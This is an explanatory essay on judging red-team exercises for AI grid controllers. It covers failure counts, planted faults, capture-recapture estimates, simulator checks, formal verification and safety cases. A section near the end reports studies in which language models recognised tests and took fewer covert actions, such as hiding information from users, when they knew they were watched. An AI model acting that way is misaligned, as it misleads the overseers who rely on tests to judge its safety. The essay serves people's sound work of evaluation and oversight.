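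British regulators are proposing more detailed expectations for cyber resilience under existing rules, in a joint consultation open until 26 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) still expects firms to have work to do, because the regulators think the added detail will lead firms to find and close gaps. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), the guidance would cover testing and other forms of assurance at banks, insurers and market infrastructure, but not at the UK branches of overseas firms.

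In 2026, the main pressure on a power company that wants to test a switching controller comes from its own caution, its insurers and its regulator's questions. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advise red-teaming such systems regularly, but a company that ignores this guidance breaks no law.

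## How can one tell whether an exercise was any good?

The number of failures a red team finds is a poor measure of an exercise. If a team reports ten dangerous failures in a grid controller, it might be a weak team that found 10 of the 100 weaknesses in a poor controller, or a strong team that found 10 of the 12 or 13 in a good one. About 90 weaknesses remain in the first case and two or three in the second. The count is even less useful if the company pays its team per failure, because variations on one failure are easy to produce.

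The share of attacks that succeed has the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when this share can measure a system's safety or an attack's strength. If 30 per cent of attacks succeed against one controller and 10 per cent against another, the second controller may be safer, or its attackers may have been less skilled.

### Better measures

Several other measures are more informative, though a team can game each of them.

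| Measure | What it helps to establish | How a team could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage compared with a random adversary on the same budget | Whether the search did better than luck | Leave training runs out of the budget |
| Share of planted faults found | How much the team misses | Find out in advance where the faults are |
| Number of distinct causes | Whether the team found more than one weakness | Split one cause into several |
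| Plausibility of the disturbances | Whether the failure could really happen | Choose generous probabilities after the search |
| Reproduction in a second simulator | Whether a simulator error caused the failure | Pick a simulator that shares the first one's code |
| Result after the fix, against a newly trained adversary | Whether the fix stops more than one attack | Give the new adversary too little training |

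Whether a learned adversary outperforms a random one can depend on whether the budget includes training runs. Suppose the learned adversary causes 40 blackouts in 1,000 test runs and the random one causes 10. If the learned adversary first needed 50,000 training runs, a random adversary given all 51,000 runs would cause about 510 blackouts. The team should also count the blackouts that occurred during training, and check whether the learned adversary found any kind of failure that the random one didn't.

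To measure variety, a team can calculate the effective number of causes,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of failures that come from cause $i$. If 100 failures come equally from five causes, the result is 5. If 96 come from one cause and one from each of the other four, it is about 1.1. Someone outside the team should decide which failures share a cause. A practical rule is that two failures have the same cause if the same repair removes both.

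A real failure may not reproduce in a second simulator. For example, a model that assumes normal voltage everywhere cannot show a voltage collapse. The team therefore needs to explain why a failure did not reproduce before discarding it.

The most demanding test is to train a new adversary against the system after it has been fixed, which Pan and colleagues did not do when they hardened their grid agent. The new adversary should start from scratch and get at least as much training as the old one. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic rounds of red-teaming, which can show whether an update has introduced new weaknesses or undone earlier fixes.

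### Planting faults

An engineer outside the team can estimate how much the team misses by planting faults in a copy of the controller. One fault might reverse the sign of a reading, and another might make the controller ignore an alarm when two particular lines are out. If the team finds eight of ten faults, its estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, though with so few faults the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

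One way to judge an exercise is to plant known failures in the system beforehand and see what share of them the team finds. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method in the early 1970s to estimate the number of real faults in software. If the team finds 80% of the planted failures and 12 real ones, and real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 12/0.8 = 15 real failures in total.

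That assumption is usually too generous, because engineers can only plant faults they can imagine, and a learned controller can fail in other ways. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that when failures emerge only in rare or critical situations, it is often unclear how to look for them. Restoring failures that the developers have fixed gives a fairer test, because those failures arose naturally, but the test still leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has found.

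### Estimating what two teams missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, does not require planted faults. Suppose two teams search the same controller independently. The first finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, so the company knows of 25 different failures.

The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all failures. If its 20 failures are two-thirds of the total, the total is 30. In general,

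$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers the two teams found and $m$ is the number they share. About five failures therefore remain unknown. Chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of three or four.

The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 60 failures, 20 easy to find and 40 hard. The table shows the average results for two teams that are both much better at finding the easy ones.

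| | Easy failures (20) | Hard failures (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 90%, or 18 | 5%, or 2 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 55%, or 11 | 10%, or 4 | 15 |
| Both find | 9.9 | 0.2 | about 10 |

The company would see the same numbers as before and estimate 30 failures, half the true total. Both teams find the easy failures, so their results overlap heavily and the search looks more complete than it is. The hard failures matter most in a rare-event exercise, so the company should read the result as "probably at least 30".

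The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in voltage and the other in communications, they will find few of the same failures, even if each finds nearly everything in its own field. Inconsistent labels also raise the estimate. If the teams describe four of their ten shared failures so differently that nobody matches them, it rises from 30 to 50. Exchanging notes makes the estimate too low. If the teams then have 14 failures in common instead of 10, it falls to about 21, and the company would conclude that it already knows almost all of them.

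### Checking the simulator

None of these measures can correct for a simulator that behaves differently from the real grid. To check a simulator, engineers take a recorded disturbance, such as the loss of a power station, and set the simulator to the same starting conditions. They apply the same disturbance and compare the simulated frequency and voltages with the recorded ones. If the two differ, they adjust the simulator and test it on an event they did not use for the adjustment.

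Comparing a simulation with records of a real event can reveal serious errors in the model. After a blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996, engineers simulated the event with the standard models of the time. The simulated oscillations died away, but the recorded ones had grown until the grid broke apart. Planners had relied on those models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry.

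NERC now requires North American planners to compare their models with the grid's real behaviour at least every two years, but they can comply by using an ordinary local disturbance. A grid with 100 small disturbances on record might have only one large one. Engineers can't use that one event both to adjust the model and to test it. It may also have happened twenty years ago, when the grid had different power stations and protection settings.

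Even fewer past records are relevant when an AI controls the grid. If it runs lines closer to their limits than human operators did, the grid enters conditions that nobody has recorded. Markets have a similar problem, because exchanges have detailed records of the 2010 flash crash but have changed their rules since then.

A simulator's good agreement with everyday events is weak evidence that it gets a cascade right. A team can partly compensate by rerunning each failure with many plausible settings for the uncertain parts of the model. A failure that occurs in 90 of 100 versions deserves more attention than one that occurs in three, unless engineers have reason to think those three are the most realistic.

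### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Some critics doubt that red-teaming makes AI systems safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on language models, most of them run by the companies that had built the models. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published specific examples, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The paper concludes that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

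The best reply to this criticism comes from the same study, which found that red-teaming in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The study found no cancelled releases, but the developers may have reduced the risks enough to go ahead. The researchers also relied on public accounts, so they could not assess what companies did privately.

Red teams for infrastructure have an advantage because it is easier to agree on whether 50,000 simulated customers lost power than on whether a chatbot's answer is offensive. The exercise can still be just for show if no result would change the company's plans. Feffer and colleagues suggest settling some questions in advance, including how much risk is acceptable and what counts as success. The company should also write down which results would delay the controller's launch.

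Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions but has narrowed to finding flaws in AI models. They want red teams to examine every stage of a system's life, from the decision to use AI to its retirement. They also warn that an exercise is "performative" if the organisation doesn't track the problems it finds, fix them, and check that the fixes cause no new ones.

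On a grid, this could mean asking whether a conventional optimiser would do the job as well as a learned controller. It could also mean looking for problems that no attack on the model would reveal, such as what happens if the company withdraws the controller after ten years, when few of its operators still know how to plan switching without it.

Some red teams already look beyond the model. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red-teaming as trying to imitate real attacks on complete systems. That answers part of the criticism, but attacking a complete product doesn't question whether the organisation should use it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI. They offer no trial showing that it finds more serious problems than narrower testing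 does. A broader exercise is also harder to score, because testers can't plant a known number of faults in an organisation's assumptions and count how many are found.

### Could proofs replace testing?

The most fundamental criticism is that no amount of testing is enough for a critical controller. David Dalrymple, who leads the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, makes this case for power grids in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025). He argues that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, repairs are often patches that create new failures, and good results do not prove how a system will behave in all conditions. He proposes that AI systems prove mathematically that they will stay within stated safety limits. A separate program would check each proof before the system went into service, and operators would then monitor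 whether the real grid still matched the proof's assumptions.

Testing cannot cover every situation, but when it finds no failures, the rule of three can still give an approximate upper bound on the failure rate under the conditions sampled. Repeating the search after each repair also catches some of the failures that the repair introduced. Neither method guarantees safety against an attacker who looks for situations the tests missed.

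#### What a proof covers

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verification program works. The user supplies the neural controller, a mathematical model of the system it controls, and a range for each input. The program tries to prove that a condition such as $F(x) > 0$ holds for every state $x$ within those ranges, including the infinitely many that testing would miss.

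The program calculates a guaranteed lower bound on $F$. If the bound is above zero, the proof is complete. If not, the program splits the range and calculates a tighter bound for each part. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts and the program can show only that the flow stays below 104 when demand is between 60 and 100 per cent of its peak. It might then find bounds of 92 for the lower half of that range and 98 for the upper half, which together prove that the flow stays within the limit. The program can also find a state that breaks the condition, or run out of time and return "unknown".

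Engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function $V$, which works like a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If $V$ falls at every step, the system must settle back to the desired state, as a ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

#### How large a grid?

The largest grid results concern single moments in time. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), neural networks proposed settings for simulated grids of 57 to 793 buses, some of them tens of thousands of times faster than a conventional program. The researchers calculated a ceiling on how far each network could exceed the grid's limits when every load was between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value.

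On the 793-bus grid, the voltages proposed by one ordinarily trained neural network broke the limits by at most 1 per cent of normal voltage in 5,000 test cases. The certified ceiling on the violation was 53 times normal voltage, far too loose to be useful. When the researchers included the worst case in training, the ceiling fell to 35 per cent of normal voltage, but the largest violation in the test cases rose to 5 per cent. The true worst case after this training could be anywhere between 5 and 35 per cent.

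The researchers describe this as the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size. It is complete in that they calculated a ceiling for every type of limit, but the networks did not always obey those limits. They removed all line overloads only on the 57-bus grid. They left limits that apply over time, such as how fast a generator can change its output, to future work.

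Proofs about behaviour over time cover much smaller systems. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural controller to make wind turbines support the frequency of a 33-node local grid. They proved stability for a simplified four-variable model, then tested the controller in a detailed simulation of the whole grid.

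The proof shows that the simplified model settles after a disturbance, but not that its frequency stays above the safety limit while it settles. In some simulated runs of that model, the frequency fell slightly below the limit. In the detailed simulation, the controller kept the lowest frequency at about 59.5 hertz, which is the limit, after disturbances of three sizes. Without the controller, the largest disturbance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 hertz. These results from the detailed simulation have the same limitations as any other test results.

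Formal verification remains difficult for national grids, which can have thousands of buses. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) notes that the computation needed rises steeply with system size. Its method uses rigorous checks for small systems and tests for medium-sized ones. LLM agents are even harder to verify, because nobody can describe every alarm and message they might receive as a range of numbers. A team could instead verify a small program that blocks an agent's unsafe commands.

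#### Errors in the model

A proof is only as reliable as the model of the grid it uses. For example, a proof that a controller is stable might assume that signals arrive instantly. The proof could be mathematically correct even if delays on the real grid would make the controller's corrections cause growing swings.

The safety limits can also be incomplete. Dalrymple gives the example of a rule that voltage must never fall below a certain level. A controller that provably obeyed this rule could still have allowed the Iberian blackout, in which the voltage was too high. Dalrymple meant the rule only as an illustration, and he wrote in June 2025, before investigators had explained the blackout.

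Verification is most useful for the parts of a system that engineers can model well. Red teams still need to look for missing limits and wrong assumptions, but they can skip failures that a proof has ruled out.

### When a model recognises the test

Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make an exercise's results more reassuring than they should be. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when they knew they were being tested. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and neither study involved a power grid.

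An AI system may recognise that a control room is simulated if demand comes in round numbers, the grid has the same layout as a published test grid, or lines fail every ten minutes. A team can make the exercise harder to recognise by using recorded data and placing a few disturbances among many uneventful days.

The team can also measure how much knowing about a test changes the model's behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without a label that identifies them as an exercise. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the team would need about 2,300 runs of each version. Even if the two rates match, the model may have recognised the unlabelled runs as tests too.

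### From findings to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people involved assumed that a plane that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe. A red team can help prevent this by attacking the safety case's argument as well as the controller.

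Suppose the power company claims that its controller will cause a major blackout no more than once in 10,000 years. It argues that the controller makes a dangerous proposal once in ten years, an automatic recheck misses one in 100 such proposals, and operators accept one in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one blackout in 10,000 years, but the result is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

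The company's exercise has already shown that they may not, because one false reading misled both the controller and the recheck. If false readings cause a tenth of the dangerous proposals, and the recheck misses all of those, the expected rate becomes

$$0.1 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1) \times 0.1 \approx 0.0011 \text{ a year}$$

or about one blackout in 900 years. A single finding has made the estimated risk 11 times higher. Until the company fixes the weakness, it must restrict what the controller may do or withdraw the claim.

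The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an exercise that finds no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. The result can also depend on the team's members, instructions and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that red-teaming is especially difficult when several AI agents interact.

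How much a clean result should reassure the company depends on how good the team is at finding failures. Suppose engineers initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the controller has a particular kind of weakness. If a team that finds such weaknesses 80 per cent of the time reports none, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17 \text{ per cent}$$

If a system has a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and a team that detects such faults only 20 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. Planted faults provide evidence of the team's detection rate, though they tend to overstate it.

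A targeted search that finds no failures also doesn't put a bound on the failure rate. To get a bound, the company needs random runs or importance weights. By the rule of three, random runs would have to cover about 30,000 simulated years without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 years.

A defensible claim might be that a team with a copy of the controller found no major blackout in 200,000 targeted simulations, after finding eight of ten planted faults. The claim should name the disturbances the team could use, the versions of the controller and simulator, and the largest real event that engineers had checked the simulator against. The company would have to review the claim whenever the grid, the controller or the operators' procedures changed significantly. If the controller is an LLM agent that the company rents, every update to the model by its developer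 counts as a significant change.
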